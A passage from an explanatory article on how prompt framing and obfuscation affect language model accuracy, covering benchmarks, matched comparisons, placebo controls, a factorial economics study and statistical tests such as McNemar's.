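# Effects of Prompt Framing and Obfuscation on Language Model Answer Accuracy

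## Direct questions, framed questions and obfuscated questions

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. People can ask a model the same question bluntly, politely, inside a role-play, after a paragraph of background, or in wording so roundabout that a reader has to work out what the question is. The correct answer is the same each time. Research on prompt framing and obfuscation examines whether models still give that answer, and how much the framing or obfuscation lowers their accuracy.

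Framing adds wording around a question that sets a tone, a situation or an expected answer without changing the facts. Obfuscation rewords or encodes a question to hide what it asks while leaving the meaning recoverable. Researchers compare both with the direct question, which is worded exactly as it appears in the test.

Users want to know whether a model answers more accurately when they are polite, assign it an expert role, cut the background out of a long message or fix the typos. People who test models want to know whether gains in test scores come from better capability or from adaptation to the test's format, a question raised by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) in *Brittlebench*, a framework for testing how sensitive models are to wording. A single score does not show whether a model did well because it is competent in the subject or because the test's phrasing happened to suit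 it.

### What a model does with a prompt

Software splits a prompt into tokens before the model processes it. A token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough average for English of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. The splits do not follow the way people read. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) shows "tiktoken is great!" split into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". With different capitalization or a leading space, the same word can become a different token, as with "red", "Red" and " red".

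The model estimates from this sequence how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The model learns to do this when developers first train it to predict the next word in a very large body of text, a stage that Anthropic's *Glossary* calls pretraining. After pretraining, the model is not especially good at answering questions or following instructions. Developers turn it into the familiar assistant by training it further on additional examples and on people's rankings of its answers.

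A model receives a question and any added role, insult or anecdote as one sequence of tokens, and any part of that sequence can shift the probabilities of what comes next. Small edits can also change the sequence more than a reader would expect. Tran (2026) points out in *perturber*, an IBM catalogue of 68 prompt changes, that a model operates on tokens and not on characters or meaning, so a typo can split a common word into fragments that rarely occurred in training. This explains why wording could affect accuracy, but only measurement can show how much it does and for which models.

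Nearly every experiment involves three settings. The first is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions, usually from whoever runs the application, that sets the model's role, behaviour or limits before the user writes anything. An example in OpenAI's *Advanced usage* makes the model an assistant that translates corporate jargon into plain English. A tester can assign a role in the system prompt or in the user's message.

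Temperature governs how random the choice of the next token is. The model gives each candidate token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and software divides every score by the temperature *T* before turning the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose a model has only two candidates, "Canberra" with a score of 4 and "Sydney" with a score of 2. At a temperature of 1, "Canberra" has a probability of 88%. This rises to 98% at 0.5 and falls to 73% at 2. Low temperatures favour the most likely answer but do not guarantee the same output each time. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how providers batch requests. Testers also cannot always choose the temperature. According to the programming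 site Real Python, Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

The last setting is reasoning effort, which applies to reasoning models. These models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and users can typically adjust how much of this a model does. OpenAI bills the steps as output tokens, even though the user may never see them. The steps matter particularly for disguised questions, because the model can use them to work out what the question is before answering.

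### Benchmarks and accuracy

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Four of them recur in this field:

- MMLU has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, took largely from practice exams and similar material.
- GPQA has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote to be hard even for someone with a search engine; *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes its most difficult subset, GPQA Diamond, as 198 questions.
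- GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school mathematics word problems, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced to test reasoning in several steps.
- AIME is an American competition for strong mathematics students, run by the MAA (the Mathematical Association of America), with 15 questions in three hours and a whole number from 0 to 999 as the answer to each.

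Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. A model's accuracy on the direct questions is its baseline, and testers compare its accuracy on every altered version with that baseline. The same accuracy can mean different things in different formats, because random guessing scores 25% on a four-option test and close to 0% on AIME.

It also depends on how the tester decides that an answer is correct. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues ended each prompt with the word "Answer:", looked at the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens A, B, C and D, and took the highest as its choice. Many later tests have the model write out the letter. Questions without options need another rule. Ghosh, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *ObfusQAte*, a set of trivia questions in plain and disguised versions, use exact match. They even out capitals, punctuation and spacing,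 then give an answer a 1 if it is identical to one on the accepted list and a 0 if it is not. With *N* questions and a mark *I*ᵢ for each, the formula is

accuracy = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *I*ᵢ × 100%

The rule is strict. Where the accepted answer is "Pope", the reply "Pope, and his relative" scores zero.

*New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's own questions from performance on the wider population of questions like them. A single accuracy figure can stand for either. Wording raises a similar problem, because a benchmark normally states each question in one way, but its users want to draw conclusions about all the other ways people ask it.

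### One question in all its forms

The question "What is the capital of Australia?" has one correct answer, Canberra, and a tempting wrong one, Sydney. The table shows the question after each of the main kinds of change.

| Kind of change | The question in that form | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct question) | What is the capital of Australia? | Nothing |
| Persona | You are a veteran geography teacher. What is the capital of Australia? | The model has a role |
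| User persona | I am a retired nurse and I keep bees. What is the capital of Australia? | The prompt describes the person asking |
| Tone | Hurry, my job depends on this! What is the capital of Australia? | Urgency; courtesy or abuse could stand in the same place |
| Leading premise | I'm fairly sure it's Sydney. What is the capital of Australia? | The prompt suggests an answer |
| Distractor | Melbourne hosted the Olympic Games in 1956 and Sydney in 2000. What is the capital of Australia? | True facts that the answer does not need |
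| Paraphrase | Which city is Australia's capital? | Other words, equally plain |
| Indirect wording | Which city is the seat of government in the homeland of the platypus? | Descriptions replace names |
| Scrambled text | Waht is the cpaital of Asutraila? | Letters inside the words trade places |
| Encoded text | Move each letter back one place in the alphabet, then answer: Xibu jt uif dbqjubm pg Bvtusbmjb? | A rule hides the letters |

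Canberra is the correct answer in every row, and every row contains the information a reader needs to reach it. A rewording that meets both conditions is an answer-preserving rewrite. Romanou and colleagues apply essentially this test when they decide whether an altered question still counts as the same one. The test is looser than requiring the meaning to stay the same. Adding a role or a plea for haste leaves the correct answer unchanged but does add something to the message, and the language model that Tran used to compare meanings often judged that such additions had changed the meaning.

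The versions from the persona to the distractor keep the direct question word for word and change only the text around it. From the paraphrase down, the question itself changes. A paraphrase is as easy to understand as the original, but indirect, scrambled and encoded wording all count as obfuscation because the reader has to work out what the question is before answering it. Indirect wording can also require extra knowledge. Someone who does not know where the platypus lives will get the question above wrong, and that mistake is weak evidence of how well they know capitals.

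Some of these categories are easy to confuse. A persona is a role for the model, while a user persona, which *Who's Asking?* (2025) calls an "inquiry persona", describes the person asking. Tone covers several things that need separate tests. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) separates polite, toxic and random additions, and the random ones help to distinguish the effect of an insult from that of any interruption. A leading premise can be an assertion or only a hint. *CaliDist* (2026) includes both, one beginning "Wikipedia claims the answer is" and the other "Do you think the answer could be". *CaliDist* classes both as distractors, although it is clearer to keep that word for added information that looks relevant but is not needed for the answer. Distractors in this sense test whether a model can ignore unneeded facts, while a leading premise tests whether it follows a suggestion, which may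 well raise accuracy if the suggestion is right.

There is no agreed classification of prompt changes. Romanou and colleagues sort them by the part of the prompt they affect: letters and words, added context such as personas, spaces or quotation marks added at either end, and paraphrase. Tran uses eleven families, including some, such as changes of page layout, that few users would think of as ways of asking a question. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) uses five levels, from typos ("gello" for "hello") to rambling. Tran notes that two studies that both test "typos" may not make the same edits. The wording the model received is therefore a better guide to what a study tested than the name of the category.

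Rewriting a question can also change its meaning so that the original answer no longer fits. Human annotators checked Ghosh and colleagues' own disguised versions of the Canberra question, but one version, meant to add misleading alternatives, asks whether the principal federal city has more people than a city famous for horse racing, or whether it rivals a certain harbour city. "Canberra" does not answer this question about population, but it is still the answer on the marking sheet, so a model that responded sensibly would be marked wrong. This is one reason a fair comparison requires inspecting the rewritten questions as well as the scores.

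### How an answer sounds, whether it is right, and whether there is one

Studies of prompting measure changes in style, accuracy and refusals, and a claim that some phrasing makes answers "better" or "worse" may rest on any of the three. If a model told to play a pirate is asked for the capital of Australia, it may reply, "Arr, that be Canberra," which changes the style but is still correct. A fluent, polite paragraph in favour of Sydney is wrong, and a refusal gives neither a right nor a wrong answer. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), for example, measures style and alignment, factual accuracy and refusals separately.

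A prompt can also change a model's behaviour without making it clearly better or worse. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) hold the input fixed, vary only the instructions, and examine behaviours such as which evidence a model selects to support a verdict. The evidence can change while the verdict stays the same, and an accuracy score would not reflect that change.

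A score can also fall when the model makes no new factual errors. Under exact match, the pirate's reply counts as wrong because "Arr, that be Canberra" is not identical to "Canberra". Refusals can have a similar effect. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 direct questions correctly. When the same questions are framed, it declines ten, including eight it had answered correctly, and gives the same answers as before to the other 90. If the tester counts refusals as errors, accuracy drops from 80% to 72%.

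Some people rephrase prompts to obtain answers that a model would otherwise refuse to give, but that concerns safeguards rather than accuracy on ordinary questions. Unintended refusals are a problem for ordinary questions too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to read transcripts, especially those of failed runs, because an average may not reveal subtle refusals, formatting errors and misread instructions.

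## How a matched comparison is built

To find out whether wording affects accuracy, testers build matched pairs of questions, each with a direct version and an altered version that have the same correct answer, and put both to the same model under the same settings. If accuracy is lower on the altered versions, the wording may be the cause, but testers first have to rule out other explanations. The two sets of scores might cover different questions, a server might have cut some answers short, the marking rule might suit one version better, or the drop might be due to chance.

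### The questions and their answers

Both versions of a prompt need scores on the same questions. Even if a tester sends every question in every version, some requests fail and leave questions without an answer to score. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, gave Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash several thousand words of instructions for a scientific profession and compared its accuracy with that under a one-line prompt, "You are a helpful assistant." On SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions, provider errors stopped 27.9% of the first calls with the short prompt but only 1.2% with the long one. When these failures were counted as wrong answers, accuracy was 54.0% with the short prompt and 71.6% with the long one, an apparent gain of 17.6 points. After Kassis retried the failed calls and kept only the questions with a valid response under every prompt in the experiment, the gain fell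 to 0.8 points.

The correct answer also has to stay the same. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the gender of patients in medical exam questions to see whether models changed their diagnoses, but first removed the questions in which gender matters clinically. If they had kept a question about a woman with signs of ovarian cancer, changing her to a man would have changed the correct diagnosis, and a model that rightly changed its answer would have looked unstable. Disguising a question can also change its correct answer in a way that is harder to notice, as happened with the Canberra question about population.

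The altered version also must not give away or distort information about the answer. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026), a small model solved competition mathematics problems either from the problem alone or after reading four earlier attempts. Reading the attempts raised accuracy from 59.7% to 88.7% when at least two were right, and lowered it from 27.7% to 15.5% when all four were wrong. That experiment was designed to measure this effect, but if a tester added a story to a question and the story happened to hint at an answer, the result would mix the effect of the story with that of the hint.

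### The model, its settings and the grader

Testers rarely think about some settings that can change a model's output, such as the hardware and the number format. These can matter even under greedy decoding, where software always takes the most likely next token and so should give the same output each time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that accuracy under greedy decoding varied across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (how many requests a server handles together). Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, got different outputs on identical hardware when they switched between two 16-bit formats for storing numbers. A tester who runs the direct questions on one machine and the altered ones on another therefore cannot attribute a small difference in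 accuracy to the wording.

Limits on response length can distort a comparison more, because they affect some questions more than others. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, accessed 38 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to one of several companies hosting the model. One host of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, stopped responses at about 4,000 tokens, while another allowed about 16,000. Reasoning models write the most on the hardest problems, so the lower limit mainly cut off responses to those. If altering a question makes a model reason for longer, such a limit can lower accuracy even when the model was on its way to the right answer. Akimitsu excluded hosts with low limits for 12 of the models and did not count cut-off responses as wrong.

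The grader has to be the same for both versions and work equally well on both. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) asked five small models to reason step by step on a science benchmark, and accuracy appeared to fall from 71–90% to 10–20%. Their marking rule looked for the correct letter only at the start of the response or the start of its last line. Changing the rule alone removed most of the drop.

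### Repeated runs

Akimitsu set the temperature to zero throughout, but in trial runs DeepSeek R1 still changed its final answer to the identical prompt in about one case in five. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains how batching can cause such variation. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on which other requests the server is processing in the same batch. When two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, the rounding can determine which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer continues from that token.

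The noise floor is how much results change when a tester runs the identical prompt again. With one run of each version, a small drop may be only noise. Kassis repeated part of the experiment three times on the same 280 questions, and the advantage of the long instructions was 1.8 points, then zero, then 0.4. Someone who had only the first run might have reported a gain. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models' work, builds the noise floor into its score. It first measures how often a grading model agrees with itself on an identical prompt, then how much further agreement falls when the wording changes.

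Repeated runs do not replace more questions. Running the same 60 questions five times gives a better estimate of how a model does on those 60, but it adds little information about how the model would do on other questions.

### Placebo controls

An insult placed before a question adds hostility, but it also makes the prompt longer and moves the question further from the start. Comparing this prompt with the same prompt without the insult measures the combined effect of all three changes. A placebo control, like the dummy pill in a drug trial, is added text of the same length or kind that lacks the feature being tested. The difference in accuracy between the two altered prompts better estimates that feature's effect.

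Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 questions, and a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead reworded a sentence in each question, altering about as many tokens, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference between the two rates could easily be chance, so the first rate alone is not good evidence of gender bias. A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording, a small but statistically significant difference. These figures count every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they don't measure lost accuracy, but a study of lost accuracy would also need a placebo like the rewording.

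The placebo has to change about as much of the text as the edit it is compared with, because the amount of rewording affects the result. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the tokens in patient descriptions, a small model changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home. When they reworded 60%, it changed 14%. In one test, they made the descriptions more emphatic by adding exclamations and words such as "really". The small model changed its answers to the same question 26 percentage points more often than when they added one neutral sentence, but only 17 points more often than when they reworded a matching amount of text. For a larger model, the gaps were 10 and 2 points.

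An effect larger than the noise floor still needs to be compared with a placebo. Yang and colleagues examined 24 combinations of edit, question and model, and found 14 in which the edit changed answers more than repeated runs did. In 12 of those 14, the effect no longer stood out when they compared the edit with a rewording.

A placebo can also be too strict. If the rewording accidentally changes the meaning, it changes answers for a legitimate reason, and the edit under test must then change even more answers to beat it. When an edit fails to beat the placebo, Yang and colleagues therefore take this to mean only that they could not tell the two apart. The edit could still have a small real effect, especially since several of their tests used only 100 descriptions. The method does detect large effects. When they swapped the patient's gender and then asked, "Is this patient male?", the small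 model changed its answer 84 points more often than after a rewording.

Placebos have also changed how losses in accuracy are interpreted. After finding that four wrong attempts made a model worse at mathematics, Farmanfarmaian replaced them with equally long attempts at other problems. With these irrelevant attempts, accuracy was 16.4 points lower than when the model started fresh. Accuracy was 4.5 points higher with wrong attempts at the problem being asked than with the irrelevant ones, a difference that could be chance. Bad advice about the problem therefore cannot explain the loss, since unrelated mathematics did at least as much harm. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026), which tests models on questions about pictures, reports the opposite result, with the content causing the loss. Persuasive paragraphs in favour of a wrong answer lowered accuracy sharply, while neutral paragraphs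 of the same length left it close to 100%.

Matching length requires choosing a unit. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaces each of a model's earlier replies in a conversation with neutral filler of exactly the same length, measured in chunks of text between spaces rather than in the tokens the model receives. Kassis matched the kind of text as well as its length by giving the model the instructions for an unrelated profession. Across nine sets of questions, the model scored on average 0.3 points lower with instructions for the right profession than for the wrong one, so the content specific to a profession made no visible difference to accuracy.

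Matching the length of the responses in the same way would be a mistake. The model produces the response, and a change in the prompt may raise or lower accuracy partly by making the response longer. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), where a persona led models to write more, treats response length as a mediator, which is one of the ways the persona has its effect. Comparing only responses of equal length can show how much of the effect comes from length, but it doesn't measure the whole effect that users would experience.

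### A factorial experiment in graduate economics

Akimitsu, an economist at the State University of New York at Albany, published a study in August 2026 that meets most of these conditions. It uses 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems on subjects such as monopoly, labour supply and bargaining. Each problem has one verified answer and a worked solution. Akimitsu has kept the problems private so that developers cannot train models on them.

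Every problem comes with and without a distractor, a passage that changes neither the answer nor the steps needed to reach it. Akimitsu calls this passage a red herring. The problems have a median length of 226 words, and the passage adds a median of 37. Both versions also come with and without the sentence "Provide a complete explanation." This gives four versions of each problem, one for each combination of the two changes, which is called a factorial design. Every response helps estimate the effects of both changes, so the design needs fewer responses than two separate experiments. It also shows whether one change alters the effect of the other. For example, a model that has to set out its steps might be less affected by the passage, which plays no part in them.

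Each of the 38 models answered all four versions of the 60 problems five times, in separate calls that carried nothing over from earlier ones. That makes 60 × 4 × 38 × 5 = 45,600 planned responses. Akimitsu scored 45,402. The other 198 were cut off or ended in an error even after retries, and were spread evenly over the four versions. A fixed rule marked 7,434 responses whose short answers it could match safely. A language model, xAI's Grok 4.3, marked the rest, and its prompt included the verified answer and the worked solution.

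The analysis is a regression, which estimates how much each change adds to or takes from the probability of a correct answer:

*y*ᵢ = β₁*d*ᵢ + β₂*e*ᵢ + β₃*d*ᵢ*e*ᵢ + γ(*m*ᵢ) + α(*q*ᵢ) + εᵢ

Here *y*ᵢ is 1 if response *i* is correct and 0 if it is wrong, *d*ᵢ is 1 if the problem contains the irrelevant passage, and *e*ᵢ is 1 if the prompt requests an explanation. β₁ is the effect of the passage when the prompt doesn't request an explanation, and β₂ is the effect of the request when there is no passage. The interaction, β₃, is the further change when both are present. Without the interaction, β₁ is the average effect of the passage over both kinds of prompt, which is the study's headline figure.

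The terms γ(*m*ᵢ) and α(*q*ᵢ) are fixed effects, which give each model *m* and each problem *q* its own baseline. A strong model gets a high γ and a hard problem gets a low α, so that differences in model strength or problem difficulty are not mistaken for an effect of the passage. The fixed effects hardly change the estimate in this study, because nearly every model answered every problem in all four versions. Adding those for problems changes the estimate from 12.4 to 12.3 points. They would matter more if the missing responses had been concentrated in one version.

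The last term, εᵢ, is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained. Two responses to the same problem share the peculiarities of that problem, including how misleading its passage is, and two responses from the same model share that model's habits. Treating all 45,402 responses as independent would make the result look far more precise than it is. Two-way clustering allows εᵢ and εⱼ to be correlated whenever *q*ᵢ = *q*ⱼ or *m*ᵢ = *m*ⱼ, and assumes no correlation otherwise. The usual formula for the variance of a coefficient is then

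*V* = *V*(problem) + *V*(model) − *V*(problem and model)

The first term covers pairs of responses that share a problem, and the second covers pairs that share a model. Pairs that share both appear in both terms, so the third term subtracts them once. The square root of *V* is the standard error, which is 2.7 points here. A separate check that resamples the problems gives a 95% confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.6 points for the loss. The interval is wide despite the many responses because its width depends mainly on the number of problems and models.

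### What the irrelevant passage did

The table gives the share of correct answers in each of the four versions.

| | No explanation requested | Explanation requested |
|---|---|---|
| Without the passage | 0.552 | 0.622 |
| With the passage | 0.436 | 0.491 |
| Loss | 0.116 | 0.131 |

The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by 6.2 points on average but did not reduce the loss from the passage. That loss was slightly larger with an explanation, but the difference was within the margin of error.

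Akimitsu describes the loss as about a quarter of the models' mean accuracy. That figure comes from dividing the 12.3-point loss by 52.5%, the average accuracy over all four versions, which the passage itself lowered. Relative to the 58.7% accuracy without the passage, the loss is 21%, or about one in five correct answers.

Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with the passage, so a few fragile models do not account for the average drop. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, improved by 0.2 points, well within its margin of error. The worst-affected model lost 27.3 points.

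Models that reason before answering were more accurate overall but lost about as many points as the others. The 17 models that reason by default fell 11.4 points, from 66.5% to 55.1%. Sixteen that can reason, but did not under these settings, fell 12.8 points, from 54.9% to 42.1%, and five with no reasoning mode fell 13.9 points, from 44.3% to 30.4%. These losses do not differ detectably, but they are 17%, 23% and 31% of each group's original accuracy, so the finding that reasoning gives no protection depends partly on measuring losses in points. The groups also consist of different models, so the comparison does not measure the effect of turning reasoning on in a particular model.

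The written explanations suggest that the passage disrupted the models' economic reasoning, not just how they presented it. When the prompt requested an explanation, the share of responses with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, while the share in which the final answer followed from the reasoning barely changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%. Most wrong answers therefore followed from the reasoning given for them, so a reader who checked only for that consistency would miss the error.

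In separate calls, Akimitsu asked the models to rate the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. They rated the versions with the passage 0.18 points easier on average, even though they answered those versions correctly less often. The evidence for this difference in ratings is weak, since one that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The passage also lowered accuracy more on the problems that models had rated easiest, by 17.6 points in the easiest quarter against 6.1 in the hardest. Part of this gap arises because 42.3% of the model-problem pairs in the hardest quarter had no correct answers even without the passage, so accuracy on those pairs could not fall. When such pairs are excluded, the trend weakens and is no longer significant at the usual 5% level.

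### Limits of the economics study

The study covers one field, and Akimitsu notes that the effect in law, medicine or programming is untested. One author built the benchmark, wrote the grading rules and analysed the results. Keeping the problems private guards against memorization, but outsiders must request them to check that every passage leaves the answer unchanged.

The models ran in their default modes, so the results do not show how well each model can do at higher reasoning effort. The temperature of zero did not apply to every model, because some reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 family, do not support the setting, and OpenRouter still accepts requests that include it.

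Grading bias is unlikely to have caused the drop in accuracy. Grok 4.3 graded most of the responses and could have graded answers to one version more harshly. But when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded a sample, it agreed with Grok on 97.6% of the answers, and the estimated loss in that sample was 15 points under either grader. The two models could share a bias, but the loss was larger among responses graded by the fixed rule (21.0 points) than among those graded by Grok (10.3 points).

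The lack of a placebo is the most important gap for interpreting the result. Akimitsu compared the irrelevant passage only with no passage, so the 12.3 points combine the effect of the passage's apparent relevance with the effect of adding any text. A fifth version of each problem, with about 37 words of plainly unrelated text, would help separate the two effects.

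## How the loss of accuracy is measured

Akimitsu's irrelevant passage lowered the models' accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, or about a fifth of its original level. The same loss can look small or large depending on which figure is reported. Neither figure shows how many individual answers changed, because changes from wrong to right cancel out changes from right to wrong. The figures also don't separate wrong answers from answers that the grading software could not read.

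### Absolute, relative and chance-corrected drops

Let *A*₀ be the baseline and *A*₁ the accuracy on the altered versions. Let *g* be the accuracy that random guessing would achieve, which is 0.25 with four options. Then

absolute drop = *A*₀ − *A*₁

relative drop = (*A*₀ − *A*₁) / *A*₀

chance-corrected drop = (*A*₀ − *A*₁) / (1 − *g*)

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, for example, accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% to 68.0% when the prompt included a short expert persona. The absolute drop is 3.6 points. The relative drop is 3.6 / 71.6 = 5.0%, a net loss of one in every twenty correct answers. The chance-corrected drop is 3.6 / 0.75 = 4.8 points.

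The correction assumes that a model answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then *A* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, which rearranges to *k* = (*A* − *g*) / (1 − *g*). In the example, the estimate of *k* falls from 62.1% to 57.3%, a relative drop of 7.7%. The table compares this case with two invented ones, also on four-option questions.

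| Change in accuracy | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Chance-corrected drop | Share of estimated knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71.6% to 68.0% | 3.6 points | 5.0% | 4.8 points | 7.7% |
| 90% to 80% | 10 points | 11.1% | 13.3 points | 15.4% |
| 40% to 30% | 10 points | 25.0% | 13.3 points | 66.7% |

The two invented models lose the same number of points, but the weaker one started only 15 points above chance and loses two-thirds of that margin. An absolute drop is enough for comparing several alterations of the same questions on one model, but it can mislead when the baselines are far apart or the tests have different numbers of options. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* describes how the company's public leaderboard adjusted for different numbers of options by subtracting the score for random guessing and rescaling the rest.

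Researchers choose *g* in different ways. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, has questions with different numbers of options, so it corrects the score on each question separately and then averages the results. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) sets *g* to the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, which exceeds random guessing if the answers are unevenly distributed. Either way, *k* is only a rough estimate of knowledge. A model that hasn't learned the capital of Australia is more likely to choose Sydney than to choose evenly among the options, and its accuracy on questions with such plausible wrong answers can fall below chance.

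### Changes that cancel out

All three formulas start from two averages. Kim, Yang and Jung (2024), in *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, looked at the individual answers behind such averages. They had a language model suggest a job suited to each question, then put the question to a model with and without the line "You are a" followed by that job. The models are now old, but the results still illustrate the problem well. One of their datasets, AQuA, has 254 algebra problems with five options each. They published percentages, which correspond to these counts:

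| | Right with persona | Wrong with persona | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without persona | 95 | 35 | 130 |
| Wrong without persona | 40 | 84 | 124 |
| Total | 135 | 119 | 254 |

The 2-point rise in accuracy, from 51.2% to 53.1%, understates how much the answers changed with the persona. Seventy-five answers, or 30% of the total, changed from right to wrong or the reverse. These are the discordant pairs, in which the model answered exactly one of the two versions correctly.

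McNemar's test estimates whether such a table shows a real difference in accuracy. If the persona has no overall effect, a discordant pair is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. The other pairs say nothing about which version does better, so the test ignores them. With *b* losses and *c* gains, the formula, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives it, is

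χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

The 1 is a correction for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. A result above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. For AQuA,

χ² = (|35 − 40| − 1)² / (35 + 40) = 16 / 75 = 0.21

which is far below 3.84. Coin tosses would produce a gap at least this wide about 64% of the time. That does not prove that the persona had no effect. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy,

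(*c* − *b*) / *n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

runs from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 8.6, where *n* is the number of questions. A test with 254 questions and this many changed answers cannot detect an effect of a few points.

Another of their datasets, Coin Flip, describes people who do or do not turn a coin over and asks whether it is still heads up. Of 500 questions, the model gained 20 with a persona and lost 90, so its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 77.4%. Here

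χ² = (|90 − 20| − 1)² / (90 + 20) = 4,761 / 110 = 43.3

Chance would produce this less than once in a billion times, and the interval for the loss runs from 10 to 18 points.

When there are few discordant pairs, testers can calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through an example with 20 problems, in which one method fixes eight errors and introduces one. Nine tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly 3.9% of the time. If all the changes go in the same direction, six are enough for significance at the 5% level but five are not, because five tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time and six do so about 3.1% of the time.

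The Coin Flip result applies to one set of responses, and the paper doesn't name the model that produced them. Averaged over three runs, accuracy on Coin Flip with personas rose from 66.9% to 75.9% for GPT-4 and from 47.5% to 59.2% for GPT-3.5, and was almost unchanged at about 95% for Llama 3 8B. Across all twelve datasets, personas lowered accuracy on four for GPT-4, two for GPT-3.5 and seven for Llama 3. Llama 3's average still rose from 78.1% to 78.4%, because its gains on the other five datasets were larger than its losses.

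One dataset can also dominate an average. When told to play a role, GPT-4 gained an average of 15.7 points across the six datasets that don't involve arithmetic. About 12 of those points came from one task, joining the last letters of four words, where its accuracy rose from 19.8% to 92.8%. The instruction probably changed how GPT-4 approached the task or presented its answer, since being told to play a role cannot have taught it to find the last letter of a word.

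The persona may not have caused all 75 changes on AQuA. Some answers would have changed on a rerun of the same prompt, which the paired table does not include. Such random changes tend to cancel out, so McNemar's test can still detect a net loss, but the number of discordant pairs overstates how many answers the persona changed. Kim, Yang and Jung use the disagreements to improve accuracy by having a model choose between the two answers. A model that always chose the correct answer when either was correct would score 66.9% on AQuA, although it could also gain from disagreements between two runs of the same prompt.

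Newer models can also have similar average scores on two wordings of the same problems while many individual results differ. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) found that GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% and 72.0% on two wordings of the same ordering problems, but in 32.9% of the pairs it answered one wording correctly and the other incorrectly.

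### Brittlebench

Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that superficial formatting could change a score by up to 76 points, a result cited in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026). Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) found that paraphrasing instructions could change which model scored best. The models in these early studies are now several generations old.

Brittlebench (Romanou and colleagues at Meta, revised October 2026) combines many kinds of prompt change and includes more recent models. Its main results cover six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA.

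The researchers first checked that the changes preserved the answers. For the four riskiest kinds (typos, deleted small words, merged words and split words), they asked GPT-5 whether each of 2,400 altered questions, 100 of each kind from each of the six benchmarks, had lost information needed to reach the correct answer. It found five that had, or 0.2%. Three experts checked a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them on 94% of it. The failures involved words essential to a question's logic, such as "greater than". Experts also rated the paraphrases written by GPT-4o, and about 98% of their ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

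An altered question can pass this check and still be much harder to read than most messages from users. By default, the typo tool alters each word with probability one half, and the spacing tool inserts up to ten spaces after roughly every tenth character. The resulting losses in accuracy are therefore poor estimates of the loss an occasional typo causes.

#### Separating difficulty from sensitivity to wording

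Romanou and colleagues also measure how consistently a model gets each question right. They give every answer a mark *Y*, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. With *D* for the question and *P* for the version of the prompt, they split the variance of the marks into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = Var_D(E_P[*Y* | *D*]) + E_D[Var_P(*Y* | *D*)]

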